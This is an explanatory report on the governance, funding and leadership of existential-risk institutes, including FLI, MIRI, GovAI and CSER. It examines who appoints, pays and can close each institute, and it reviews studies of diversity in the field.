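FLI's finances changed with a gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him half of their coins to promote it, and he gave some of them to FLI. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* page values the gift at $665.8 million, though that was its paper value. In 2021 FLI reported $670.5 million in contributions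 and a $123.6 million loss on asset sales, and it ended the year with $537.1 million. The gift's size was not widely known until Bordelon (2024) reported it for Politico in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*. At the time, FLI had only about two dozen employees.

Buterin attached no conditions to his donation. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says on its *Finances* page, as of November 2026, that he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. FLI also refuses money from governments, big technology companies and any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, including Musk's SpaceXAI. Tallinn is the only donor with a vote. In an earlier version of the page, FLI called him the one exception to its rule that donors do not influence its positions. In the newer version, it describes him as one of five directors, bound by the same conflict-of-interest rules as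 the others.

Buterin's complaints are good evidence that FLI is independent of him. In March 2026 he wrote that his gift did not mean he agreed with its politics, and warned that big political campaigns on AI safety could end in authoritarianism or a backlash. According to TodayOnChain's *Vitalik Buterin questions political pivot by AI safety group*, he had expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million for the coins he donated, because there were few buyers, but it raised about $500 million. He could only object in public, whereas a donor who gave year by year could have declined to renew.

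The Future of Life Institute recorded $372.7 million in grants to other charities in 2022, and its net assets fell to $11.6 million. That year the new Lightcone Foundation, a Nevada charity, received $162.6 million from related organisations, according to its return on Siviq. The foundation is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong. The foundation's four directors were Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn, and it counted only one of them as independent.

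Lightcone now pays for almost all of FLI's work. It gave FLI $45.2 million in 2025, and a single donor supplied 99% of FLI's income that year. FLI's net assets at the end of 2025 were $4.3 million, a little over a month's spending. FLI writes that part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, but most of that money must therefore be held outside FLI.

This makes the founders much harder to remove than they would be with their five seats alone. If outsiders one day held a majority on FLI's board and dismissed Aguirre, the founders could stop Lightcone's grants if they still ran it, and FLI would have to find a new donor within weeks. Lightcone may eventually run out of money, though. It held $147.7 million at the end of 2022, which would cover a little over three years of grants at the 2025 rate, unless it has received more since.

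For tax purposes, FLI and Lightcone both exist to support a third charity, the Future of Life Foundation. In 2024, most of FLI's directors also sat on that foundation's board, where they formed a majority. American law usually treats a charity with one dominant donor as a private foundation, which pays heavy taxes if it lobbies. A charity that supports another can avoid that classification, which is useful to FLI because it spent $401,201 on lobbying in 2024.

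FLI had given grants since Musk's donation, but Buterin's money made it a large funder. Its grants rose from $7.5 million in 2024 to $26.7 million in 2025. The 2024 grants included $1.5 million for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and $750,000 for the Federation of American Scientists to study AI's effect on global risk. FLI had earlier helped pay for a director at CSER. Smaller groups now depend on FLI's support, much as FLI once depended on Open Philanthropy's.

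### The Swedish grant

In 2022 the Nya Dagbladet Foundation in Sweden asked FLI to fund a media project. The foundation shared its leadership with a small online newspaper, also called Nya Dagbladet. In August FLI sent the foundation a letter of intent for $100,000, but FLI rejected the proposal in November and never paid the foundation anything. On 15 December Expo, a Swedish magazine that monitors the far right, asked FLI about the grant, and on 13 January 2023 the magazine reported that FLI had offered money to a pro-Nazi group.

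FLI gave its account five days later in its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023). FLI had first thought the newspaper was right of centre and anti-establishment, and had noticed that it opposed stationing nuclear weapons in Sweden. Later checks found, among other things, that the newspaper endorsed "ethnopluralism", a far-right doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart. FLI wrote that it finds racism and antisemitism despicable and would never knowingly support such a group.

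FLI defended itself by pointing to its seven-step process for making grants. After the first vetting, FLI tells an applicant that it intends to fund them. It sends a binding contract only after further checks, which this proposal failed. "Our vetting was insufficient but our due diligence process succeeded", FLI concluded. The dates support an important part of this defence, since FLI rejected the proposal weeks before any journalist called.

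Critics replied that FLI had told the foundation in the letter that it had approved the grant and would transfer the money promptly once the foundation was registered. Most applicants would have read that as a final decision. Speaking to VICE World News, Tegmark blamed a vetting failure. VICE reported that FLI had revoked a "grant agreement", and FLI objected that there had never been one. FLI was probably right legally, but it had promised more in the letter than it admitted in its statement.

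Awkwardly for FLI, Tegmark's brother, a journalist, had written for the newspaper. FLI said that he was not paid, that the proposal requested no money for him, and that he planned no further association with the newspaper. If that is accurate, he had nothing to gain financially. FLI did not explain how the proposal had reached it or whether Tegmark had told the other directors about the connection, questions an outside director would have been well placed to ask.

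FLI was also slow to explain itself. Tegmark's mother had died on the day Expo made contact, the treasurer was on maternity leave and the secretary was travelling. None of this was their fault, but FLI had no one else ready to give a full answer, even though it had half a billion dollars the year before.

FLI promised more internal review of grants and, in suitable cases, external review. Before going further with an applicant it did not know well, it would examine the organisation's people and history. Its conflict policy followed thirteen months later and does not mention the affair. The policy's clause on relatives deals with owners and employees, so in the same case it might not cover a brother who wrote without pay. But even the appearance of a competing interest counts as a potential conflict under the policy, so Tegmark would almost certainly have to disclose the connection and leave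 the room.

A majority of outside board members would have made FLI's answer about the brother easier to believe, though they might not have spotted the newspaper's politics any sooner, since the failure there was one of basic checking.

### Is founder control a good idea?

The same five people have governed FLI for twelve years. In roughly that time, CSER has had four heads, and Oxford has closed two institutes whose researchers could do little to prevent it. FLI's staff and grantees have a fair idea of who will make decisions next year, which is very useful to anyone planning long research.

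A small board whose members trust one another can also act fast. FLI had to sell a volatile memecoin in a thin market, and it raised perhaps twenty times the most Buterin had expected.

It is harder to judge whether FLI has stayed true to its purpose. The founders have turned down money from AI companies, including one owned by their first big donor, and a board chosen for its business connections might have been more willing to take it. But Buterin thinks FLI has drifted from the technical work he meant to support into politics. The founders presumably see politics as a better way to pursue the same purpose, and only they have a vote on the matter.

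There is no public sign that the founders have abused their position. The auditors approved the 2025 accounts without reservation, and FLI reported no misuse of its assets in 2024. The case against founder control is about what would happen if the founders made a serious mistake together, fell out, or had to replace one of the founders, which they have never done. Donors used to provide some discipline because they could stop giving, but Buterin's gift removed most of it, and FLI has not added outside directors to replace it. Adding two would barely slow FLI down, and the founders would still have five of the seven votes.

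### The four questions for FLI

1. Who appoints the head? The board does, and Aguirre, the present head, is one of its five members. All five are founders.
2. Who can dismiss the head? The board can, probably with three votes. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark would need one ally to do it, and could probably block it with Aguirre's help.
3. Who pays? The Lightcone Foundation supplied nearly all of FLI's income in 2025. Four of FLI's founders ran Lightcone in 2022, and its money very probably came from Buterin's gift.
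4. Who can close the place? The board could dissolve it, and Lightcone could starve it of money. Buterin can do neither.

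## Handing over from founders at MIRI and the Centre for the Governance of AI

The founders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) have kept its board and its top job. At two other independent nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), someone other than the founder now runs daily affairs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, chaired its board in 2024 and was its best-paid employee. Allan Dafoe, who founded GovAI, works for Google DeepMind and has no seat on GovAI's board.

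### MIRI's executives

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page. Other people have held the top executive post since at least 2009.

| Head | Title | Dates | Next role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Vassar | President | 2009–2012 | On MIRI's board in 2014 |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Executive director | 2011–2015 | Researcher at GiveWell, which evaluates charities |
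| Nate Soares | Executive director | 2015–2023 | President of MIRI |
| Malo Bourgon | Chief executive | Since June 2023 | |

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Muehlhauser with making the institute more professional and improving its reputation with donors. Under him, MIRI cut back its public outreach from 2013 to concentrate on the mathematics of safe AI. Krakovna (2015) congratulated Soares on replacing him in *MIRI's New Executive Director*. Soares, a former Google software engineer, wrote in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares* that he had managed two volunteer theatres and co-founded "a startup or two", but had never held a professional leadership role.

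Bourgon joined in 2012, soon after finishing a master's degree in engineering. In 2016, MIRI made him chief operating officer and second-in-command, and he took over finances, events and the operations staff (MIRI, 2016). He had therefore done much of a chief executive's work for seven years before he got the title. Soares called the 2023 handover "in large part an enshrinement of the status quo".

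### Who sits above the chief executive

MIRI's board has had the same five members since 2018: Yudkowsky, Soares, Edwin Evans, Anna Salamon and Blake Borgeson. In May 2026, MIRI's *Team* page still listed all five, and gave Bourgon's title as chief executive and Soares's as president. Bourgon has never been on the board. He is called chief executive because MIRI, as it explained in 2023, avoids the title "executive director" for anyone who is not a board member.

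MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, lists three of the institute's five directors as independent. These were almost certainly Evans, Salamon and Borgeson, who were unpaid and each worked about an hour a week. FLI counted two independent directors. If MIRI's board decides by simple majority, Yudkowsky and Soares need one more vote to dismiss Bourgon, who has no vote, and Evans, Salamon and Borgeson could together outvote Yudkowsky.

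The 2023 reorganisation gave Yudkowsky more formal power. He replaced Evans, an unpaid director who had chaired the board since at least 2014. MIRI made the change to reflect "the de facto reality that his views get a large weight" in its strategy. MIRI was candid about this, but the change made a founder the chair of the board that supervises the new chief executive.

Yudkowsky's pay also rose sharply that year. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* page records $188,233 for him in 2022, $573,477 in 2023 and $599,970 in 2024. Bourgon received $241,531 in 2024. The board set officers' pay that year using salary data from comparable employers, and members with a conflict of interest recused themselves from the discussion and the vote. The tax returns do not explain the increase. MIRI had paid almost exactly $600,000 to a researcher, Edward Kmett, in 2021, but few institutes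 pay their board chair more than twice as much as their chief executive.

### Who chose the turn to advocacy?

MIRI changed its strategy and its chief executive at about the same time. By early 2024 it had concluded that further AI development would, by default, lead to human extinction. It put policy and public communication ahead of technical research and called for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. This largely reversed Muehlhauser's turn away from outreach ten years earlier.

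The new strategy fits what Yudkowsky and Soares already believed. According to Bourgon, both had lost hope in the research directions they had favoured and had found no promising new ones. They also wrote the strategy's best-known product, the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Bourgon also contributed to the change. Soares wrote that growing public concern about AI had opened "new social and political possibilities" and that Bourgon was better placed to use them. MIRI gave Bourgon more authority over its direction, and he wrote the announcement of the new strategy in January 2024.

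He also oversaw a large shift in spending. According to MIRI's audited accounts for 2025, outreach rose from $1.8 million in 2024 to $3.8 million in 2025, or from 35% to 68% of spending on programmes. Research fell from $3.2 million to $1.8 million. Advertising went from $250 to $350,309, probably because of the book. These figures understate how far MIRI had already moved by 2024, because its "research" that year included work on AI regulation and on verifying international agreements.

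MIRI's staff also changed. An older team page lists five researchers working on the mathematical foundations of AI. Only two of them, Benya Fallenstein and Sam Eisenstat, remained in May 2026. By then, ten of the 21 staff below the leadership worked in communications, writing or outreach, and four researched the technical side of AI governance.

Bourgon seems to have gained control over how MIRI carries out its strategy, while Yudkowsky, the founder, and Soares, the previous head, kept much of their influence over what the strategy is. But all three apparently supported the turn to advocacy, so that decision does not show whose view would win in a dispute. The best evidence on that comes from a smaller disagreement in 2023, when the three men had different views about which technical research was most promising. In many organisations the chief executive would have decided which research to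 fund, but MIRI's board gave each of them a separate budget for the research he preferred.

### The four questions for MIRI

1. Who appoints the head? The board does, and Bourgon is not a member. Yudkowsky and Soares have two of its five votes.
2. Who can dismiss the head? The board can, probably with three votes. The three unpaid directors could do it even if Yudkowsky and Soares objected.
3. Who pays? MIRI relies heavily on past gifts. It received $25.8 million in contributions in 2021, and by July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given it more than $14.7 million in total. In 2025 it spent $7.7 million and took in $4.6 million, of which the largest part was investment income.
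4. Who can close the place? The board can. At the end of 2025 MIRI had about $12 million available, enough for some 19 months at that year's rate of spending, so no donor could close it quickly.

### Why GovAI left Oxford

Dafoe started GovAI as a research group at Yale in 2016 and brought it to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Sandberg writes that GovAI left Oxford in 2021 "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" imposed by the philosophy faculty's administration.

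GovAI gave a different account at the time. DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior job, and Oxford would not let Dafoe hold posts at both. The university also told the team that GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on Dafoe's appointment there. GovAI added that it had already considered becoming a nonprofit, partly because of the "much lower administrative overhead", and that most of its wider community already worked outside Oxford.

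Both accounts are probably right. The job offer explains why GovAI left when it did, and the restrictions help explain why it didn't try harder to stay. Oxford could in principle have appointed another director, but the faculty had frozen FHI's hiring the year before. Unlike Sandberg, who was writing as FHI closed, GovAI had a reason to be tactful in 2021, because Toby Ord and several other FHI staff needed the university's approval to work with it.

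GovAI gave up some advantages by leaving Oxford. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2020*, Dafoe called Oxford "a rich intellectual environment" and praised the group's growing links with the politics and computer science departments and the new ethics institute. GovAI kept some of these advantages at first. When it relaunched as a nonprofit, it was still in the same building as FHI, and its acting director, Ben Garfinkel, remained an FHI research fellow.

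### From Dafoe to Garfinkel

Dafoe originally planned to keep co-leading GovAI while working at DeepMind. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this was a conflict of interest, because DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose share price could depend on AI regulation, one of GovAI's main subjects. The commenter later withdrew a claim that Alphabet must try to maximise its share price, but the conflict of interest did not depend on that claim.

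GovAI replied that anyone with a clear conflict would stay out of the relevant decisions. It also wanted a board on which no one sector (industry, policy or academia) had a majority, and later said it did not accept money from private companies. These were reasonable protections against a biased decision about a particular paper, but they would have worked less well for a co-leader, who also influences which subjects the staff study.

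By the relaunch, GovAI had changed the plan. It announced that Garfinkel would lead the organisation and that Dafoe, as president, would advise it and collaborate on research. GovAI has not said whether the objection influenced the change. Garfinkel had been a founding member of the Yale group and already headed FHI's AI governance team, so he knew the work well.

GovAI had an advisory board of Dafoe, Ord, Ajeya Cotra, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, but no governing board yet. The Centre for Effective Altruism was its temporary fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that handles a new project's money until the project can do so itself. The sponsor's board is normally responsible for that money, so although GovAI had left Oxford, it was not yet fully independent.

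By late November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page listed a board of directors with four members:

- Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge
- Helen Toner, interim executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Toner and McCauley came from the advisory board, Ding had been a GovAI affiliate, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had been FHI's administrator before running Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). GovAI therefore seems to have filled its board with people it already knew. However, none of them founded GovAI or is on its staff, so they are better placed than FLI's founders to judge the head's performance. Whether the board meets GovAI's original aim depends on how one classifies Toner, because two other members are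 academics and her centre is a policy institute within Georgetown University.

In November 2026, Garfinkel was executive director of GovAI and Dafoe was only an affiliate. This handover went much further than MIRI's, where Yudkowsky stayed with a vote, a salary and a research budget. Dafoe had good reasons to step back, because he had a demanding job at a company whose interests could conflict with GovAI's research.

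GovAI has also changed a lot under Garfinkel. It once described itself as a research community but now calls itself a think tank, and it has offices in Washington and London. More than 100 people a year take part in its full-time fellowships.

### The four questions for GovAI

1. Who appoints the head? The board would normally do so. Garfinkel took over before GovAI had announced a governing board, so Dafoe and the other early leaders probably made that choice.
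2. Who can dismiss the head? The board can, probably with three of its four votes. A tie would leave Garfinkel in place.
3. Who pays? Philanthropists paid for the start. By July 2022, GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy and more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* (2022) page.
4. Who can close the place? The board can. GovAI (2026) describes itself as an American corporation with a British subsidiary, so Oxford has no say.

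### Working without a host university

GovAI's clearest gain from independence was the freedom to hire. It relaunched with a core team of ten. In November 2026 its website listed 60 people, 50% more than FHI had at its peak, and six of them worked mainly on recruitment. Over the same years, FHI shrank until it closed. Governments and donors also became far more interested in AI after 2022, so independence doesn't explain all of GovAI's growth. But under the faculty's freeze, GovAI could not have used that interest to hire anyone.

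Because MIRI is independent, it can change direction quickly. It doubled its outreach spending in one year without asking a faculty whether advertising was a proper use of research staff's time or donors' money. It can also appoint whomever it likes. Bourgon came to MIRI with a master's degree and rose through operations, a background that would have ruled him out as CSER's director.

Pay is another advantage. Fifteen people at MIRI, which had 28 employees, earned more than $100,000 in 2024. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician, received $296,735. FHI had to keep to Oxford's pay scales. High salaries help an institute compete with AI companies for staff, but they use up its savings faster. MIRI's net assets fell from $29.6 million at the end of 2021 to $12.4 million four years later.

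Academic standing is harder to replace. A university gives a young researcher a title that other employers recognise, and colleagues in other departments who can point out mistakes. GovAI has made up for part of this loss by publishing in *Science* and at major AI conferences, and by keeping affiliates at several universities. MIRI has done less, and for years it kept some of its research secret, so outsiders could not check that work or learn from it.

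Outsiders can see much more of MIRI's finances than they could of FHI's. Anyone can look up Yudkowsky's salary, and an outside firm audits the accounts. The audit checks the figures but does not assess whether AI is likely to kill everyone. At a university, appointment panels and periodic reviews give academics from other fields some chance to question an institute's ideas. At MIRI that job falls to the board, and two of its five members wrote the book that sets out the institute's case.

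## How alike and how connected the leaders are

Although the institutes appoint and dismiss their heads under very different rules, critics of existential risk studies argue that the field's leading figures are alike and closely connected. The connections are easy to document, but the likeness is harder to measure because there seems to be no published survey of the heads, and first names are poor evidence of gender or ethnicity.

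### Ten current heads

The table's last column gives the date of the latest evidence for each post, or the date the head was due to start. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Cooperative AI Foundation are borderline cases because their work on AI extends beyond existential risk.

| Institute | Head | Country | Training or main field | Founder? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
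| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | S. M. Amadae | Britain | Political science | No | June 2026 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Rachel Adams | Britain | Literature, human rights law, philosophy | No | May 2026 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Angus Mercer | Britain | Law; master's from Oxford | Yes | 2024 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Ben Garfinkel | US and Britain | AI governance | No | November 2026 |
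| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Anthony Aguirre | US | Physics | Yes | July 2026 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Malo Bourgon | US | Engineering, to master's level | No | May 2026 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | Seth Baum | US | Geography; doctorate from Pennsylvania State | Yes | July 2026 |
| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | Nick Bostrom | Unconfirmed | Philosophy | Yes | September 2026 |
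| Centre for Future Generations | Thomas Lingard | Belgium | Corporate advocacy | No | Started March 2025 |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Brigit Goebelbecker | Unconfirmed | Government strategy | No | Due October 2026 |

The ten leaders trained in different fields. Only Bostrom is mainly a philosopher, although philosophers founded or co-founded several of the early institutes. Baum studied optics, applied mathematics and electrical engineering before taking a doctorate in geography, with a dissertation on discounting in climate change assessment (Baum, 2025, *Curriculum Vitae*). Adams has degrees in English literature, international human rights law and philosophy (UN Global Compact, *Dr. Rachel Adams*).

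Several leaders came from outside research. Mercer is a lawyer who worked as a policy adviser and speechwriter at Britain's Department for International Development, according to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Angus Mercer* page. Lingard began in technology at Unilever, the consumer goods company, and founded its global advocacy team in 2011, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Thomas Lingard* page. Goebelbecker spent two years at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, before becoming the Cooperative AI Foundation's first chief executive, according to the foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*.

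Adams leads the Leverhulme Centre with Stephen Cave, its academic director, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*. Cave has a Cambridge doctorate in philosophy and was once a British diplomat, according to XPRIZE's *Stephen Cave* page.

The heads are more alike in where they have studied and worked. At least five of the ten have been at Oxford or Cambridge: Bostrom, Garfinkel, Mercer, Amadae and Adams. Amadae and Adams qualify automatically because they run Cambridge centres. At least seven of the ten institutes are British or American. But these ten are not a random sample, and a list that started with institutes in Brussels or Nairobi would look different.

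An institute's location is also weak evidence of its head's nationality or outlook. Baum has American and German citizenship. Amadae came to Cambridge from a tenured post in Helsinki. Adams holds an honorary research post at the University of Cape Town and co-led the drafting of the African Union's AI strategy, according to Globethics' *Rachel Adams* page.

### Who could choose someone different

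Four of the ten heads founded the institute they run, and none of those four institutes is a university centre. The next table gives brief answers to the four governance questions for the institutes in earlier sections and for the Leverhulme Centre.

| Institute | Who appoints and can dismiss the head? | Who pays? | Who can close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI (closed 2024) | Oxford | Mostly Open Philanthropy in later years | Oxford |
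| GPI (closed 2025) | Oxford | Open Philanthropy and private donors | Oxford |
| CSER | Cambridge | Donors, with some course fees | Cambridge |
| Leverhulme Centre | Cambridge | The Leverhulme Trust, from 2016 | Cambridge |
| FLI | A board of its five founders | The Lightcone Foundation | The board |
| MIRI | A board of five, one of them a founder | Mostly savings from past gifts | The board |
| GovAI | A board of four, with no founders or staff | Philanthropists | The board |

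The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is closer to FLI than to GovAI. According to the centre, its two founders, Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, both held staff posts and sat on its board in 2024. The board also had outside members, including someone from the Tony Blair Institute, so the founders did not govern alone as FLI's do.

These rules affect how quickly the leadership could change. Cambridge could pick a very different director for CSER at the next vacancy, as it did when it chose the historian Matthew Connelly. At FLI, a different kind of head would need the votes of founders who have governed together since 2014. When founders stay for a long time, they therefore slow changes in leadership, even if they have no preference for people like themselves.

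### Counting the field's authors

The best statistics on the field describe its authors. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for documents containing "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". A global catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill a significant fraction of all humans or greatly reduce well-being worldwide. In July 2024 they found 3,437 documents, far more than the 455 that Sundaram and Mani found in Scopus. This is partly because Jehn and colleagues searched for two terms and included full texts where they could.

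Many of the documents had little to do with human extinction. A medical paper might use "existential risk" for the threat an illness poses to a patient. Jehn and colleagues used bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite many of the same works, and a program then grouped the documents into clusters. The team discarded documents with few or no links to the rest, read titles and abstracts, and dropped the clusters that most of the researchers judged irrelevant. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters, on subjects such as AI, climate change, pandemics and food security.

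The program gender-guesser, which infers gender from first names, classified around 75% of authors as male. The share was around 85% in the cluster on global resilience and food security, and only the clusters on pandemics and biotechnology had close to equal numbers of men and women. None of the ten authors with the most documents was female.

Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that the program may get individuals wrong and leaves out people who are neither men nor women. They argue that wrong guesses are not a problem because they report only totals, but errors do not always cancel out. Still, modest errors would change the result little. If the program misread 5% of men as women and 5% of women as men, a true male share of about 78% would show up as 75%. It would be more serious if the program often failed on names from particular languages. They give no failure rate in the methods section,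 and they do not explain there whether someone with twenty papers counts once or twenty times.

Authors in the United States and Britain contributed around 60% of the publications. Germany, Australia and Canada also had substantial shares, and very few authors worked outside the rich countries of the OECD. These figures show where authors work, so a Kenyan researcher employed at Cambridge would count towards Britain's total. The search used two English phrases, so it would miss a Japanese paper on nuclear winter that used neither, as well as much English-language research on nuclear war, which uses other terms. The figures therefore probably overstate the British and American share of all research on such dangers.

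Most of the study's authors had a stake in the field. Florian Jehn works at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, and three of his eight co-authors were at CSER. Open Philanthropy paid for the research. The two most prolific authors in the results, Baum and ALLFED's David Denkenberger, commented on drafts. There is little sign that these ties softened the findings. The cluster with the most lopsided gender balance is the one closest to ALLFED's work. The data and code are public, so anyone can repeat the count.

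Jehn and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to the disciplines the field drew on, such as philosophy and some of the sciences, and partly to barriers such as biased professional networks and a lack of female role models in leadership. They did not test these causes against one another. Science in general has more male than female authors, so the 75% figure alone does not measure how much of the imbalance is specific to this field. They recommend mentoring, regional research hubs and funding for researchers outside the main countries.

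### From authors to leaders

If most people in a field are men, its institutes may have few or no women as heads even when the choice of heads is unbiased. Suppose that a quarter of the people who might run an institute are women, and that ten institutes each pick a head at random. The chance that none of the ten is a woman is 0.75^10, or about 5.6%, and the chance that exactly one is a woman is about 18.8%. There would therefore be one woman or none about 24% of the time.

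If bias cut the chance of choosing a woman for each post to 10%, one woman or none would be chosen about 74% of the time. That result is three times as likely with the bias as without it, so it should make a reader more suspicious, but it is far too common under fair selection to prove bias. Thirty heads would provide a much better test, because fair selection from the same pool would produce two women or fewer only about 1% of the time.

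The ten most prolific authors are all men. Ten random draws from a field that is 75% male would produce no women about 5.6% of the time. But many of the ten work on food security, and ten draws from a group that is 85% male would produce no women about 20% of the time. Prolific authors also write papers together, so one productive team can put several colleagues on the list. The all-male list could therefore reflect a further barrier between joining the field and becoming prominent in it, or a few busy teams in the field's most male area.

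Authors are a doubtful comparison group for heads. Mercer came from government and Lingard from business, and Bourgon worked in operations at MIRI. If boards increasingly hire managers and policy specialists, the relevant figure is the share of women among those people, which may be higher or lower than 25%. By contrast, CSER's 2022 advert asked for a doctorate and an international research record, so its pool of candidates was much closer to the field's senior authors.

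A fair way to judge how alike the heads are would be to ask them to describe themselves. GCRI did something like this in early 2023, after its deputy director and a research associate left within about a month. In *GCRI Statement on the Demographic Diversity of the GCRI Team, January 2023* (Baum, 2023), Baum and the research director, Tony Barrett, wrote that the remaining team consisted "exclusively of White males from very similar backgrounds", and they were not happy about it. On its undated team page, GCRI still acknowledges its lack of diversity, and Baum (2026) still lists him as its executive director.

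The statement is unusually direct evidence, but it covers one very small institute. GCRI's description of itself would have been false a few weeks earlier, which shows how quickly the make-up of such an institute can change. A count of leaders taken in a single month can therefore mislead, especially when it covers only ten people.

### Beard and Levy's survey and interviews

For *Diversity and Inclusion in Existential Risk Studies*, SJ Beard and Suzy Levy asked people how they experience the field, which counts cannot show. Beard was CSER's academic programme manager, and Levy is an outside consultant on diversity and inclusion. The University of Cambridge funded the project through Beard's research fellowship.

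They began with a survey of five short, optional questions, announced in CSER's *New Survey into Diversity and Inclusion in Existential Risk Studies* (2022). It took no more than ten minutes. Respondents could answer four of the questions by ticking a box, writing their own answer or doing both. Anyone who knew the field could reply, including people who felt it had excluded them. Respondents stayed anonymous unless they volunteered for an interview.

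Beard and Levy then held what CSER describes as "a dozen interviews", some with people at the centre. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning the interviewer prepares questions but can follow up on the answers. Together, the survey and interviews included researchers and operations staff at CSER and other institutes, and people at advocacy groups, support bodies and funders.

The participants described many different experiences of marginalisation and exclusion, which Beard and Levy concluded had "subtle and complex impacts" on the field. Few researchers felt confident about dealing with diversity and inclusion, and the field was struggling to respond to prominent events as they unfolded. The abstract does not name the events, but the obvious candidates are the collapse of FTX, days before the survey opened in November 2022, and Bostrom's publication of his 1996 email less than two months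 after it opened.

In *Study on Diversity and Inclusion in Existential Risk Studies*, a summary for CSER's website, Beard and Levy report that funding came up repeatedly in interviews, with some people struggling to get it and others becoming unwilling to ask certain bodies for support. People in either position might lose contacts as well as money, or limit what they worked on. Interviewees thought this could be holding back the field's growth and creativity.

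The recommendations cover five areas:

- representation
- how researchers construct their research
- funding and leadership
- respectful dialogue
- research culture

They therefore go well beyond hiring. An institute could recruit a more varied staff and still leave the newcomers unable to raise money or unwilling to disagree with senior colleagues. Connelly, then CSER's director, responded that "we have work to do" and made inclusion a key goal of the centre's 2024 conference. CSER also added a disclaimer that the report's opinions were the authors' own and not necessarily the centre's.

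The study is good evidence that these problems exist but weak evidence of how common they are. Respondents volunteered, and the invitation specifically welcomed anyone who felt excluded, so the share of respondents with bad experiences could be far above the share in the field. This was still a sensible way to find out what exclusion looks like, because a general staff survey would miss people who had already left. CSER's summaries do not give the number of respondents.

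A dozen interviews could also miss a problem that affected one person in ten. If the interviewees were chosen at random, that would happen about 28% of the time. Beard's colleagues may have spoken more freely to someone who knew the field, or less freely to someone they would see at work the next day. Having Levy as a partner probably helped, though a CSER researcher led the project she was guiding.

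Beard and Levy studied the whole community, so their findings do not show that the heads of institutes are alike. An institute can exclude people or treat everyone well whether or not its head is a typical Oxford philosopher. Their findings about funders are more relevant to who leads, since someone who cannot or will not ask the main donors for money would have great difficulty running most of these institutes.

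### The same people in several places

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has worked for or advised at least five institutes. He managed FHI's administration, became CSER's first executive director and helped establish the Leverhulme Centre. He sits on GovAI's governing board and is a senior adviser to GCRI, a role Baum describes in *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor* as providing guidance for the institute's work. GCRI's team page still lists Ó hÉigeartaigh's old job at CSER, so old links between institutes can easily be mistaken for current ones.

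Baum, in turn, was both a research affiliate of CSER and a member of its advisory board in January 2025. For several years, then, a past or present head of each institute advised the other, though neither could appoint or dismiss anyone at the institute they advised.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has even more links with CSER. Mercer's profile describes him as a research affiliate of CSER, though he was not on CSER's list of affiliates in January 2025. Dannreuther and James Ginns, who led the think tank's work on risk management, were both on it. Jess Whittlestone, the think tank's head of AI policy in 2024, had been a senior researcher at CSER. Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, was another of CSER's 26 affiliates. Adams was an associate of the Leverhulme Centre before becoming its executive director, and Amadae was likewise an affiliate of CSER before leading it.

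Jaan Tallinn's links matter more because he also provides funding and has a vote. He co-founded both CSER and FLI, sat on CSER's advisory board in January 2025 and was still on FLI's governing board in July 2026. He therefore had ties to both organisations when FLI helped pay for CSER's director.

### The same donors

Open Philanthropy funded FHI, GPI, FLI, MIRI and GovAI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn's main channel for giving, funded CSER and GovAI. FLI itself funded FHI and CSER.

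In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp also drew attention to the field's shared donors, among them Tallinn, Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. Cremer was then at FHI and Kemp at CSER, both of which depended on such donors.

The size of a grant is a poor measure of how much an institute depends on it. MIRI can live on savings for more than a year, while CSER must keep raising money for short contracts, so a small grant to CSER may matter more than a large one to MIRI. Donors' conditions also differ. Open Philanthropy set hiring targets for FHI, while Vitalik Buterin attached no conditions to his gift to FLI.

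### What the ties prove

These ties can create conflicts of interest. When FLI considered funding CSER, Tallinn had reasons to favour the centre that were unrelated to its application. There is no public evidence that he swayed the decision, but readers would need to know whether he took part in it. FLI could show this by publishing who withdrew from the discussion.

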